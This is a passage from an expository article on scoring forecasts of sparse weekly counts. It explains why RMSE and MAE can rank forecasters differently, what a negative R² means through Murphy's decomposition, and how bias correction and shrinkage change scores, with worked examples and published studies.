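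A reader who has the weekly point forecasts and the outcomes can attach a distribution to each forecast and calculate a logarithmic score. The score then depends on the distribution the reader chooses as well as on the forecaster's skill. A constant forecast of 1.5 would score 2.42 with a Poisson distribution and 1.56 with the negative binomial distribution.

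## Why RMSE and MAE can rank two forecasters differently

On the twelve weeks, always forecasting 0 gives a lower MAE but a higher RMSE than always forecasting 1.5. Reversals like this have three common causes. The forecasters may report different quantities, one the median and the other the mean. One may make small errors every week while the other makes rare but large ones. Or both may have flaws that affect one measure more than the other. These causes often occur together, and the two scores alone can't separate them, though simple arithmetic narrows the possibilities.

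### The gap between RMSE and MAE

As noted earlier, RMSE² equals MAE² plus the variance of the error sizes. Expanding a square shows why. If a is the size of a week's error, the MAE is the mean of a and the MSE is the mean of a², so

variance = mean of (a − MAE)² = MSE − 2 × MAE² + MAE² = MSE − MAE²

Brassington (2017), in *Mean absolute error and root mean square error*, suggests plotting each forecaster as a point, with its MAE on one axis and the standard deviation of its error sizes on the other. By Pythagoras's theorem, the point's distance from the origin is the forecaster's RMSE.

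A forecaster with the lower MAE therefore has the higher RMSE only if the extra variance in its error sizes is larger than its advantage in squared MAE. Always forecasting 0 gives a squared MAE of 2.25, which is 1.42 lower than the 3.67 from always forecasting 1.5. But the variance of its error sizes is 7.08, which is 3.67 higher than the other forecaster's 3.41, so its MSE is higher by 3.67 − 1.42 = 2.25.

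The ratio of RMSE to MAE shows how much the errors vary in size. As the limits given earlier imply, it ranges from 1, when all errors are the same size, to √n. For normal errors centred on zero, MAE is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard deviation, so the ratio is √(π/2), or about 1.25. For Laplace errors centred on zero, the ratio is √2, or about 1.41.

| Forecaster | MAE | Standard deviation of error sizes | RMSE | RMSE/MAE |
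|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1.50 | 2.66 | 3.06 | 2.04 |
| Always 1.5 | 1.92 | 1.85 | 2.66 | 1.39 |
| Always 2 | 2.17 | 1.62 | 2.71 | 1.25 |
| Always 2.5 | 2.50 | 1.35 | 2.84 | 1.14 |
| Last week's count | 2.42 | 3.04 | 3.88 | 1.61 |

*Root mean square error or mean absolute error?* (2022) proposes using the ratio of RMSE to MAE to identify the shape of the error distribution, since long tails raise it and short tails lower it. The theory applies to errors spread symmetrically around zero, which sparse counts rarely produce. A constant forecast of 2 has a ratio of 1.25, the same as for normal errors, but it is exactly two events too high in seven of the twelve weeks and seven too low in another.

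A low ratio doesn't mean a forecast is good either. Always forecasting 20 would give an MAE of 18.5, an RMSE of 18.7 and a ratio of 1.01, because the forecast is far too high every week. As Brassington notes, both measures approach the size of the bias as the bias grows.

### When one forecaster reports the median

Gneiting's simulation of 100,000 days isolates the effect of reporting different quantities, because its "statistician" knows the distribution of each day's asset value. That value is the square of a normally distributed number with mean 0 and a variance, σ², that changes from day to day. The statistician knows σ², which is also the mean of the day's value.

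| Forecaster | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Statistician, reporting means | 5.07 | 0.97 |
| Statistician, reporting medians | about 5.8 | 0.86 |
| Pessimist, always 0.05 | 7.61 | 0.96 |

The squared error in the middle row is an estimate. The median of a day's value is 0.455σ², which is 0.545σ² below the mean, so reporting medians instead of means adds (0.545σ²)², or 0.297σ⁴, to each day's expected squared error. The variance of a day's value is 2σ⁴, which averages about 5.07, so the average increase is about 0.75.

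The statistician has the same knowledge in both rows but can't get the best score on both measures with one set of forecasts. The "optimist", who always forecasts 5, ranks first on a measure that divides each error by the forecast, so each of the three original forecasters ranks first on at least one measure.

Researchers and businesses also tend to use different measures. In the 2008 volume of the *International Journal of Forecasting*, Gneiting counted 32 papers that scored forecasts, of which 21 used squared error and 10 absolute error. In a 2007 survey of businesses and organisations, 9% of respondents used squared error and 36% absolute error. The same forecasts may therefore score well in a journal paper but badly on a company's measure.

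The same thing happens with current forecasting software. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, tested TimesFM-3, a large neural network that Google released in August 2026 for forecasting series it was not trained on. One of their simulated processes has demand in 30% of periods, averaging five units when it occurs, so its mean is 1.5, the same as that of the twelve weeks. TimesFM-3 gives nine quantiles for each period, and its point forecast is the median. Ebrahim and colleagues also scored the average of the nine quantiles, which is closer to a mean. The table gives scaled versions of MAE and RMSE (MASE and RMSSE), each as a range over four lengths of past record:

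| Forecast | MASE | RMSSE | Bias, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0.668 to 0.718 | 0.785 to 0.825 | −0.72 to −0.67 |
| TimesFM-3, median | 0.683 to 0.780 | 0.774 to 0.806 | −0.67 to −0.57 |
| TimesFM-3, average of quantiles | 0.915 to 1.002 | 0.694 to 0.760 | −0.06 to −0.01 |
| Mean of past demand | 0.924 to 0.975 | 0.692 to 0.744 | −0.07 to −0.02 |

The two TimesFM-3 rows come from the same predicted distributions. Reporting the mean instead of the median makes the scaled MAE about 30% worse and the scaled RMSE 6% to 10% better, and almost removes the bias. The median forecasts seem to beat the mean of past demand by a wide margin on absolute error, but always forecasting 0 does even better, and a shop that stocked to the median forecasts would keep running out. Ebrahim and colleagues conclude that the network has no advantage over simple benchmarks on this process.

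### Croston's method and the zero forecast

Croston's method, the standard method for intermittent demand, is also meant to forecast the mean. It keeps running averages of the size of nonzero demands and of the number of periods between them. The forecast is the average size divided by the average interval. Both averages change only when a demand occurs, so the forecast stays the same through a run of periods without demand.

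Suppose the method starts from the first event of the twelve weeks, in week 2, with an average size of 1 and an average interval of 2. Each new value gets a weight of 0.1 and the old average 0.9. After week 8, the average size is 1.09 and the average interval is 2.2, so the forecast is 0.50. The nine events in week 9 raise the average size to 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1.09 = 1.88. The average interval falls to 2.08, so the forecast for the following weeks is 0.90.

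Prestwich, Rossi and colleagues (2013), in *Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting*, compared a variant of Croston's method with always forecasting 0 and with exponential smoothing, a running average that changes every period. In one simulation, demand occurred in a fifth of the periods and was almost always a single unit. Over 100,000 periods they found:

| Forecaster | MAE | MSE |
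|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0.201 | 0.202 |
| Exponential smoothing | 0.321 | 0.169 |
| Croston's method | 0.318 | 0.163 |

Forecasting the true mean of 0.2 every time gives an error of 0.8 in a fifth of the periods and 0.2 in the rest, which makes the MAE 0.32 and the MSE 0.16. Croston's method came very close to both values, so its high MAE is what a nearly perfect forecast of the mean would get.

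When demand occurs in half the periods, every number from 0 to 1 is a median, so any forecast in that range has the same expected MAE. All three forecasters had an MAE of 0.50 to two decimal places in this case. Prestwich and colleagues still count this as a wrong ranking, because smoothing scored 0.49945 and Croston's method 0.49962.

Prestwich and colleagues call MAE unreliable because they take it as an axiom that Croston's method must rank above smoothing, and smoothing above always forecasting 0. They reject any measure that gives another order, and MAE does so repeatedly. MSE gives the required order until demand comes in streaks. In a simulation where each period had a 0.7 probability of matching the previous one (demand or no demand), smoothing had a lower MSE (0.245) than Croston's method (0.264), so they call MSE unreliable too.

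The axiom is more doubtful here than the MSE. Expected demand is 0.7 after a period with demand and 0.3 after a period without it. Forecasting these values gives an MSE of 0.21, while always forecasting 0.5 gives 0.25. Smoothing beats the constant forecast because it follows the streaks a little. Croston's method does worse than the constant forecast, partly because it doesn't lower its forecast during a run of empty periods. The MSE correctly ranks smoothing above Croston's method for anyone who wants the expected demand in the next period.

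Prestwich and colleagues propose comparing forecasts with the underlying mean instead of the actual demand. In the test with streaks, they used the overall mean of 0.5, and the mean squared gap was 0.013 for Croston's method and 0.028 for smoothing. The forecaster who correctly predicts 0.7 or 0.3 would always be 0.2 away from that mean and score 0.04, worse than either method. But their definition allows the mean to change over time, and this forecaster would score 0 against the correct changing mean.

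The case for the axiom comes from stock management. Teunter and Duncan (2009), in *Forecasting intermittent demand*, compared methods on spare parts from Britain's Royal Air Force and argued that single-period errors are the wrong test for such demand. Croston's method clearly beat a moving average when they looked at stock levels and at how well each method met its service targets. This is good evidence for using Croston's method to manage spare parts, but it doesn't show that the method gives the best forecast of next week's count on every series. Prestwich and colleagues accept that other researchers may reasonably reject their axiom.

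### Errors that are spread differently

RMSE and MAE can rank two forecasters differently even when neither is biased. Suppose forecaster A predicts every quiet week exactly and correctly identifies the two busy weeks, but swaps their event counts. Forecaster B is off by one event in ten quiet weeks and by two events in each busy week.

| | Seven weeks with 0 | Two weeks with 1 | Week with 2 | Week with 9 | Week with 5 | Total forecast | MAE | RMSE |
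|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 18 | 0.67 | 1.63 |
| Forecaster B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 18 | 1.17 | 1.22 |

Both forecasters predict the correct total of eighteen events. A has the lower MAE because it is wrong only twice, and B has the lower RMSE because it is never wrong by more than two. Willmott, Robeson and Matsuura point out that a single model's RMSE can likewise rise while its MAE falls. They treat this as a defect of RMSE, but an ambulance district might well prefer B because its forecasts are never more than two calls too low.

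Published tables usually leave out the weekly errors, but the identity recovers something about them. Ahn and Lee (2026), in *Linear Temporal Structure and Short-Term Persistence of Conflict Activity in Middle Eastern Countries*, forecast weekly numbers of conflict events in 14 countries. They fitted ARIMA models to the years 2017 to 2024 and tested them on the first half of 2025. Their table lists the countries by RMSE, and Iran and Israel are the only two that change places under MAE. The last two columns below follow from the first two:

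| Country | RMSE | MAE | RMSE/MAE | Standard deviation of error sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 75.33 | 42.27 | 1.78 | 62.4 |
| Israel | 70.00 | 66.13 | 1.06 | 23.0 |
| Qatar | 0.59 | 0.25 | 2.36 | 0.53 |

For Israel, the forecast missed by roughly the same amount most weeks. Ahn and Lee made all the forecasts from data up to the end of 2024, without updating them as new weeks came in. Such forecasts tend to settle near a flat line, so the most likely explanation is that the actual level of conflict stayed well above or below that line for the whole period.

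For Iran, the standard deviation of the error sizes was larger than their mean, which points to a few very bad weeks. The test period had about 26 weeks. A forecast that missed by 24 events in 24 of those weeks and by 258 events in the other two would get almost exactly these scores, though other patterns would too. The twelve-day war of June 2025, in which Israel struck sites across Iran, is a probable cause.

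Each row describes a different country's series with its own model, so the reversal doesn't show which model is better. The table ranks countries by how large the forecast errors were. Comparing forecasters would require scoring two of them on the same country's weeks.

When Ahn and Lee had more than one suitable model for a country, they averaged the forecasts, giving more weight to models with a lower RMSE in the test period. As they say, no one could have made that combined forecast in advance. The weighting affects the rows for Iraq, Türkiye, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia, but not those for Iran and Israel, which each had only one suitable model.

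### Forecasters who are imperfect in different ways

If the median equals the mean, the two measures reward the same forecast. This is nearly true of large, steady counts, yet the rankings can still differ. Suppose a city has about 200 emergency calls a week, with a standard deviation of 14 around a rate that is known in principle. Forecaster C gives the right rate in nine weeks out of ten, but ignores public events and is off by 50 in the tenth. Forecaster D works from rough records and is off by 14 every week. Both are too high as often as too low. If chance variation is roughly normal, the expected scores are:

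| Forecaster | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the rate every week | 11.3 | 14.1 |
| C, off by 50 in one week out of ten | 15.2 | 21.2 |
| D, off by 14 every week | 16.4 | 19.9 |

The forecaster who knows the rate ranks first on both measures. C and D swap places because neither knows it. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) cites a theorem by Holzmann and Eulert that gives the general rule for scores consistent for the same quantity. If one forecaster has all of another's information and more, and both use their information perfectly, the better-informed one has the better expected score on every such measure.

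Real forecasters rarely meet those conditions. *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026) summarises Andrew Patton's result that rankings can differ when a forecast comes from a wrong model or contains estimation error, or when each forecaster uses information that the other lacks. For example, one might follow the weather and the other the school calendar.

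Ehm and colleagues also show how to find where two forecasters differ by breaking a score down into simple decisions. Suppose a planner can prevent the harm from all of a week's events by taking a precaution that costs as much as the harm from θ events. The planner takes it whenever the forecast is above θ. If y events occur, a wrong decision leaves the planner worse off than the right one by the difference between y and θ, measured in events' worth of harm.

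With a threshold of 0.5, forecaster A's forecasts lead to the right decision in all twelve weeks. Forecaster B's lead to needless precautions in the seven empty weeks and no precautions in the two weeks with one event, when they were needed, for a total extra cost of 4.5. With a threshold of 6, B's forecasts lead to the right decision every week. A's lead to no precaution in the week with nine events, at an extra cost of 3, and a needless one in the week with five, at an extra cost of 1, for a total of 4.

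The summed squared error is twice the total loss from wrong decisions over all possible thresholds, which is 32 for A and 18 for B. The summed absolute error is the total width of the threshold ranges that lead to wrong decisions, regardless of the size of the loss. It is 8 for A and 14 for B. For example, a forecast of 5 for a week with 9 events leads to a wrong decision at every threshold from 5 up to 9, but the loss falls from almost 4 at the bottom of that range to almost nothing at the top.

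A planner with one known threshold can ignore both totals and compare the forecasters' losses at that threshold. If one forecaster has the lower loss at every threshold, it does better on every score consistent for the mean, including squared error.

### Averages over many series

Kislinskii and Hameed (2026), in *Are Gradient Boosting Models Suitable for Intermittent Demand Forecasting?*, tested seven methods on monthly demand for 5,000 of the Royal Air Force's spare parts. Over a twelve-month test, CatBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, had the lowest MAE, at 1.93, but the second-highest RMSSE, at 0.70. IMAPA, which combines forecasts made at several time scales, had a higher MAE, at 2.29, but a lower RMSSE, at 0.60. Kislinskii and Hameed attribute the difference in rankings to occasional large errors by CatBoost.

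That may be right, but without the bias a reader can't rule out that CatBoost tended to forecast too low. The two measures also weight the parts differently. An average of raw errors mostly reflects parts with high demand, whereas RMSSE scales each part's error by that part's past variation. The measures could therefore disagree if CatBoost did well on high-demand parts and badly on the rest, or the reverse, even without any unusually large errors.

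Averaging RMSEs across series can change which forecast ranks best. Hodson points out that taking the square root of the MSE doesn't change the order of the models. This holds for a single set of errors, but may not hold when a researcher takes the root for each series and then averages the roots. If each test lasts only one month, its RMSE is the absolute value of its one error, so the average RMSE is the MAE.

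Suppose each part has a one in five chance of a single sale in any month, as in the simulation by Prestwich and colleagues. These are the expected average RMSEs:

| Length of test | Always 0 | Always 0.2 (the mean) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 3 months | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| 12 months | 0.42 | 0.39 |

In short tests, RMSE averaged over parts favours forecasts near zero, much as MAE does. The air force data fit this pattern, since rounding IMAPA's forecasts to whole numbers, which turns small ones into 0, lowered its RMSSE by 14% in the three-month test, 9% in the six-month and 4% in the twelve-month. Averaging the scaled squared errors over all parts before taking a single root would avoid the problem.

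### When the order depends on one week

In the twelve weeks, a single count decides whether always 2 beats always 0 on squared error:

| | Summed absolute error, always 0 | Summed absolute error, always 2 | Summed squared error, always 0 | Summed squared error, always 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve weeks | 18 | 26 | 112 | 88 |
| Without the week of nine | 9 | 19 | 31 | 39 |

Over all twelve weeks, always predicting 0 gives the lower MAE, while always predicting 2 gives the lower RMSE. Without the week of nine events, always predicting 0 gives both the lower MAE and the lower RMSE.

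RMSE and MAE could rank these two forecasts differently even without an extreme count. Of two constant forecasts, the one nearer to the test mean has the lower squared error, so always 2 beats always 0 whenever the mean is above 1. The other eleven weeks had nine events in total, so any count of four or more in the remaining week brings the mean above 1. With exactly three events in that week, the two forecasts would tie at a total squared error of 40. Always 0 would have the lower absolute error whatever that week's count.

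The reversal therefore shows that the mean of a sparse series is hard to estimate from a short record. The estimated mean is 0.8 from eleven weeks and 1.5 from twelve, while the median is 0 in both cases.

### Checks for a reader

The bias is the quickest check. If the forecaster with the lower MAE forecast far fewer events than occurred, it was probably forecasting the median, and the choice between forecasters depends on whether the user needs the median or the mean. The bias can't be larger in size than the MAE, and the two are equal in size when every miss is in the same direction. For Israel, a bias close to 66 in either direction would confirm that the forecasts were consistently too high or too low.

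If the weekly forecasts are available, it also helps to list each forecaster's two or three largest errors and rank the forecasters again without them. This shows how much the ranking depends on those weeks, but is no reason to drop a real outbreak from the score. In both busy weeks, forecaster A was off by four events and B by only two, which is more useful to a planner than either average. If a report gives only the scores, a ratio of RMSE to MAE well above 1.25 is a reason to ask for the weekly errors.

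Every comparison of forecasts for sparse counts should include a forecast that is always 0, since readers can calculate its scores from just the mean and variance of the counts. Babai (2014) says this zero forecast makes little sense for stock control but is acceptable as a benchmark. If it has a lower MAE than both forecasters, the one with the lower MAE of the two may only have stayed closer to zero.

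## What a negative R² says about a forecaster

Four of the five simple forecasters have a negative R² on the twelve weeks, which means each had a larger summed squared error than the mean of those same twelve weeks. A forecaster with a slightly negative R² may therefore still have beaten the average of past weeks.

A negative R² means that a model fits worse than a horizontal line at the sample mean, but people often think it means more than that. In 2021, a user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, complained on its mailing list that the software had returned an R² of −5.76, although econometrics books put R² between 0 and 1. Sebastian Raschka replied that the function works fine and correctly explained what the negative value means. Wittmann (2021), in *Regarding negative value of sklearn.metrics.r2_score and sklearn.metrics.explained_variance_score*, added that a negative R² reflects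 a model that predicts the opposite trend. That is only one possible cause, because forecasts that tend to rise and fall with the counts can also have a negative R².

### How much worse than the mean

R² compares squared errors, which makes shortfalls look larger than they are in events per week. Rearranging its formula gives the forecaster's RMSE as a multiple of the baseline's:

RMSE / baseline RMSE = √(1 − R²)

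An R² of −0.1 means an RMSE 5% above the baseline's, −0.5 means 22% above and −1 means 41% above. The scikit-learn user's −5.76 means an RMSE 2.6 times the baseline's. A constant forecast of 2 has an R² of −0.04 on the twelve weeks, so its RMSE is only 2% above the baseline's, a difference few planners would notice.

Positive values also look smaller when converted to RMSE, since an R² of 0.1 corresponds to an RMSE only 5% below the baseline's. The World Meteorological Organization uses this conversion in its rules for scoring seasonal forecasts, the *Standardized Verification System (SVS) for Long-Range Forecasts (LRF)*.

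### Murphy's decomposition

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split R² into parts that point to the cause of a low score, in *Skill Scores Based on the Mean Square Error* (1988). Write f̄ for the average forecast. Each week's error then has three parts:

f − y = (f − f̄) − (y − ȳ) + (f̄ − ȳ)

The last part is the bias, which is the same every week. Now square both sides and average over the weeks. The first two parts each average to zero, so their products with the bias disappear. If s_f and s_y are the standard deviations of the forecasts and the outcomes, and r is the correlation between them, what remains is

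MSE = s_f² + s_y² − 2 × r × s_f × s_y + bias²

Divide by s_y² and subtract the result from 1. With k = s_f / s_y and b = bias / s_y, this gives

R² = 2rk − k² − b²

*Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria* (Gupta, Kling and colleagues, 2009) writes it this way for hydrologists, who call R² the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency. Murphy's version, r² − (k − r)² − b², equals it. *Representable but Unlearned* (2026) points out that the identity needs no assumption about how the data arose.

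Only the term 2rk can be positive. The other two are the costs of varying the forecasts and of being too high or too low on average. These are the terms for the forecasters with a negative R²:

| Forecaster | 2rk | −k² | −b² | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.32 | −0.32 |
| Always 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Always 2.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Last week's count | −0.25 | −0.86 | −0.02 | −1.13 |

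The constant forecasts have a negative R² only because they are biased. Repeating last week's count has almost no bias, and its R² is negative mostly because the forecasts vary nearly as much as the outcomes without tracking them.

Very different combinations of r, k and b can produce the same R², so the WMO asks forecasting centres to publish all three. *Mean squared error, deconstructed* similarly argues for splitting up the squared error, and applies several such splits to three streamflow models at 1,021 American river gauges.

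### Bias and changes of level

A forecaster that gives the same number every week has k = 0, so its R² is −b². A forecaster that always gives 0 has a bias of −1.5 events per week, and the variance is 7.08, so its R² is −(1.5²)/7.08 = −0.32.

Because b measures bias in standard deviations, the penalty depends heavily on how much the series varies. Always forecasting 0 would score about −53 on the Quebec emergency calls, where the mean is more than seven standard deviations above zero. The same forecast misses every event in the twelve weeks too, but this lowers R² by only 0.32. Gupta and colleagues warn that models tuned for R² may get the total volume of water badly wrong on highly variable rivers. Overdispersed counts carry the same risk. On the twelve weeks, forecasting a third too few events, a shortfall of one every two weeks, would lower R² by only 0.04.

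Bias can also hide real information. If r and k are both 0.5, an unbiased forecaster has an R² of 0.25. A bias of half a standard deviation, which is 1.33 events per week in this series, reduces that to zero.

A change in the level of the series between the training and test periods often causes such a bias. The training mean of 2.5 has an R² of −0.14 because the earlier weeks were busier. In the airline example from *R-squared as Forecast Evaluation Metric*, the training mean's R² of −8.24 implies that the forecast was 2.9 standard deviations too low.

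Ahn and Lee's conflict forecasts for Israel may be another case. If the forecast was flat and missed in the same direction every week, the variance of the outcomes was RMSE² − MAE² = 70.00² − 66.13² = 527, and R² was 1 − 4,900/527 = −8.3. The same model could have fit the data from before 2025 quite well.

The decomposition doesn't show whether the bias came from a change in the level of the counts or was there all along. *Representable but Unlearned* warns that a large bias term describes the gap in errors without establishing why the model acquired the bias. Errors from earlier weeks can help separate the two cases. If the forecaster was unbiased until the test period, the level probably changed, but if its forecasts were always one event too high, it already needed correcting.

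According to *On typical range, sensitivity, and normalization of Mean Squared Error* (2011), when researchers tune and score a river model on the same data, a negative R² implies severe mass balance errors in the data, meaning that the recorded amounts of water don't add up. Presumably, tuning can remove excess variation from the forecasts but can't correct the records. A forecaster predicting new weeks hasn't been tuned to those weeks, so excess variation remains a possible cause of a negative R².

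### Forecasts that vary too much

Without bias, R² equals k × (2r − k), so it becomes negative as soon as k is more than twice r. Suppose a forecaster's numbers have a correlation of 0.3 with the outcomes:

| k | R² | RMSE compared with the baseline's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 5% lower |
| 0.4 | 0.08 | 4% lower |
| 0.6 | 0 | equal |
| 0.8 | −0.16 | 8% higher |
| 1.0 | −0.40 | 18% higher |

The forecaster has the same information in every row. With k = 0.8 its R² is −0.16, and shrinking its forecasts towards their average until k = 0.3 raises R² to +0.09. This shrinkage multiplies each forecast's distance from the average by 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. If the average is 1.5, a forecast of 5.5 becomes 3.0 and a forecast of 0 becomes 0.94.

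In Murphy's version of the formula, the best k is always r, since the middle term is then zero and R² reaches r². Good forecasts of the expected count therefore vary less than the counts, because they leave out the variation due to chance.

This can look like timidity. Gupta and colleagues explain the difference with two regression lines. The slope for predicting outcomes from forecasts is r/k. When k = r, this slope is 1, so a forecast of 5 precedes five events on average. The slope for predicting forecasts from outcomes is rk, which is then r². With r = 0.3 and the mean and variance of the twelve weeks, the typical forecast for a week that turned out to have nine events would be only 1.5 + 0.09 × 7.5 = 2.2. Someone who looks back at the busy weeks will think the forecaster missed them, even though the forecasts were right on average.

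Gupta and colleagues regard this underestimation of peaks as a defect, and propose a score that rewards a k of 1:

KGE = 1 − √[(r − 1)² + (k − 1)² + (β − 1)²]

Here β is the average forecast divided by the average outcome. For an unbiased forecaster with r = 0.3, KGE is 0.30 when k = 1 and 0.01 when k = 0.3, so the k = 1 version scores higher even though its R² is −0.40. That ranking may suit an engineer who needs a simulated river to have realistic floods, but a planner who wants the expected count is better served by the smaller k.

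Excess variation in forecasts often comes from estimating a model on too little data. *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (Kelly, Malamud and Zhou, 2022) describes a model with one predictor whose estimated coefficient is many times too large. This error tends to make R² negative but doesn't change the correlation between forecasts and outcomes.

A regression can have a negative expected R² even when its predictor explains some of the variance, because its coefficients must be estimated. Guo and Wachter (2026) calculate this effect in *Forecast-Agnostic Portfolios* for a single weak predictor and t periods of past data. Chance error in the historical average adds about 1/t of the variance to its expected squared error. The regression requires two estimates, which add about 2/t. Its expected R² against the historical average is therefore the share of variance that the predictor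 truly explains, minus 1/t. With 52 training weeks, 1/t is about 0.02, so a predictor that explains 1% of the variance has an expected R² of about −0.01.

With many predictors, the loss can be much greater. *Designing for Prediction* (2026) estimates that 1,821 variables in a smartphone study explain about 22% of the variance in people's sociability. The model researchers built from them had an R² of only 0.088 on new data, and a larger sample would have recovered more of the 22%. A forecaster with a poor R² may therefore do better with the same predictors and a longer record.

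### Repeating last week's count

The forecaster that repeats last week's count is a special case of excess variation. In a long, stable series, its forecasts are the outcomes shifted by a week, so they have the same mean and standard deviation. Then b is 0, k is 1 and r is the correlation ρ between one week's count and the next, which leaves

R² = 2ρ − 1

This R² is negative whenever the correlation is below 0.5. If the weeks are independent, it is −1, because the difference between two independent counts has twice the variance of one. WMO gives the same threshold of about 0.5 for any unbiased forecasts that vary as much as the outcomes.

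If the correlation between consecutive weeks is 0.3, last week's count helps predict this week's, but repeating it as the forecast gives an R² of −0.40. Forecasting the mean plus 0.3 times last week's deviation from it gives an R² of +0.09. Meteorologists call this damped persistence. For a correlation of ρ, its R² is ρ², and *Potential root mean square error skill score* (Mayer and Yang, 2024) gives its RMSE as √(1 − ρ²) times the standard deviation of the outcomes.

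The WMO advises never using the undamped last value as the standard of comparison for squared error, because other forecasts beat it so easily. *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* notes that meteorologists had known for more than 30 years that a combination of the mean and the last value is more accurate than either alone, but that this had little effect on how they judged forecasts.

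The M5 competition's RMSSE divides a forecaster's RMSE by that of a forecast that repeats the last value, so it can be below 1 even when R² is negative. In a stable series, the last-value forecast has an MSE of 2(1 − ρ) times the variance, where ρ is the correlation between consecutive weeks. A forecaster with an RMSSE of 0.9 has an RMSE 10% below that of the last-value forecast, but if the weeks are independent, its R² is 1 − 2 × 0.81 = −0.62, and forecasting the mean would have given an RMSSE of 0.71.

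### Low MAE and good decisions despite a negative R²

A negative R² doesn't determine how a forecaster ranks on MAE. Always forecasting 0 gives an R² of −0.32 but the lowest MAE of the five forecasters, because 0 is the median weekly count.

Mayer and Yang show how much this choice can affect squared error. They compared 32,400 sets of day-ahead solar power forecasts, each covering a year. The set with the lowest RMSE cut RMSE by 36.13% relative to the best combination of the mean and the last value, while the set with the lowest MAE cut it by 33.65%. They calculated that the best linear correction of each set's bias and spread could bring these reductions to 36.42% and 36.07%, so the two sets contained almost equally good information.

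This kind of correction can do less when counts are sparse. If a forecaster reports medians and the median is 0 every week, the forecast is constant, and no correction can recover what the forecaster knew. Mayer and Yang also caution that the corrected figure measures potential accuracy, since a badly biased forecaster can score well on it.

Forecasts with a very negative R² can still lead to the right decision every week. Suppose a forecaster gives 20 for each of the two busy weeks and 0 for the other ten. Its summed squared error is 352, so its R² is 1 − 352/85 = −3.14. An ambulance district that calls in a reserve crew whenever the forecast is above 4 would still call it in for only the two busy weeks. The forecasts have a correlation of 0.92 with the outcomes, but k is 2.8, so a district that hired staff in proportion to the forecast would waste a lot of money.

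### Profits from forecasts with a negative R²

Finance researchers have taken this argument furthest, because a trader can profit from getting the direction right. Suppose a forecaster predicts that shares will return 3% more than cash next month, and they return 1% more. The squared error is 4, compared with 1 for a forecast of zero, but anyone who bought shares because of the forecast still earned more than they would have in cash.

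Kelly and colleagues tested this with models of the American stock market that turn 15 standard predictors into as many as 12,000 variables, sometimes training them on only twelve months of data. R² was well below zero for the vast majority of the models. Trading on the forecasts still raised the annualized Sharpe ratio (the average return above cash divided by its volatility) by about 0.47 compared with holding the market.

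Guo and Wachter went further and dispensed with the numerical forecast. They took the 46 predictors that Goyal, Welch and Zafirov had found disappointing and built a portfolio from each one, using only data available at the time:

1. Subtract the predictor's past average from its current value, and hold shares in proportion to the difference.
2. Reverse the position if this rule has lost money so far.
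3. Scale the position to a constant target risk, and never hold or bet against more than three times the money invested.

The median R² of the 46 predictors was −0.0025. The portfolios still earned an average of 0.16% a month beyond what their exposure to the market explains (their alpha), with a t-statistic of 4.57. Guo and Wachter then simulated predictors that had genuine predictive power but were about as weak as the original 46. In the median simulation, the average R² was −0.0022 and the average alpha was 0.11% a month. In this setting, one should expect useful predictors to have a slightly negative R².

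The profits are weaker evidence of forecasting skill for the complex models. Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, shows that with twelve months of training data their forecast is just a weighted average of the last twelve returns. Recent months usually get more weight because the predictors change slowly, and the weights shrink when the predictors are volatile. The method therefore buys after rises whether or not the data support it. When Nagel altered the returns so that rises tended to precede falls, the method placed the same kind of bets and lost money.

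*(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the same models' success to their correlation with the historical average return. Centring the predictors properly removed the forecasting power.

These criticisms don't directly refute Guo and Wachter, whose portfolios use a different rule and keep an alpha of 0.15% a month after an adjustment for volatility timing. A more practical limit is that, in their own results, the predictors' average alpha fell to 0.007% a month after publication, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Guo and Wachter think traders competed the profits away, and note that the alphas were at least as high before the original study periods as during them.

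The scale of a forecast matters more to most people who plan for weekly events than it does to a trader. A fire service that staffs for 20 calls and gets 7, for example, has to pay the idle crews. The finance argument applies better to a choice between two actions, such as whether to call in a reserve crew, but even then the planner needs a threshold that suits the forecaster's scale.

### Correcting bias, shrinking and averaging

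The simplest remedy for bias is to subtract the average error of earlier weeks from each new forecast. If the bias stays the same, this adds b² to R². Shrinking deals with excess variation, and a regression of past outcomes on past forecasts does both at once:

corrected forecast = average outcome + (r/k) × (forecast − average forecast)

The averages, r and k all come from earlier weeks. If they hold in the new weeks, R² rises to r².

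Averaging the forecast with the mean is cruder but doesn't require estimates of r and k. Weighting the two equally halves k. For the forecaster with r = 0.3 and k = 0.8, this raises R² from −0.16 to +0.08, almost the best possible 0.09. For repeating last week's count in a stable series, it changes R² from 2ρ − 1 to ρ − 0.25, which is positive when the correlation ρ is above 0.25.

Limiting extreme forecasts can also raise R². For the 46 predictors, Guo and Wachter found that Campbell and Thompson's rule of replacing negative forecasts with zero raised the median R² from −0.0025 to −0.0006. Capping forecasts at twice the historical average instead raised it to −0.0009, though the cap lacks that rule's economic justification. Much of the rule's benefit may therefore come from removing extreme values.

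None of these remedies adds information. If r is 0, the best k is also 0, and the corrected forecaster forecasts the mean. Guo and colleagues prove a similar result for ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients. When the predictors contain no signal, the best penalty is infinite and the model forecasts the historical average.

Fitting the correction on the test weeks themselves gives an R² of r², which can't be negative however bad the forecaster was. The forecaster that gave 20 for the busy weeks and 0 for the others would go from −3.14 to 0.85. The correction replaces 20 with 7 and 0 with 0.4, the average counts in the two busy weeks and in the other ten, which nobody could have known beforehand.

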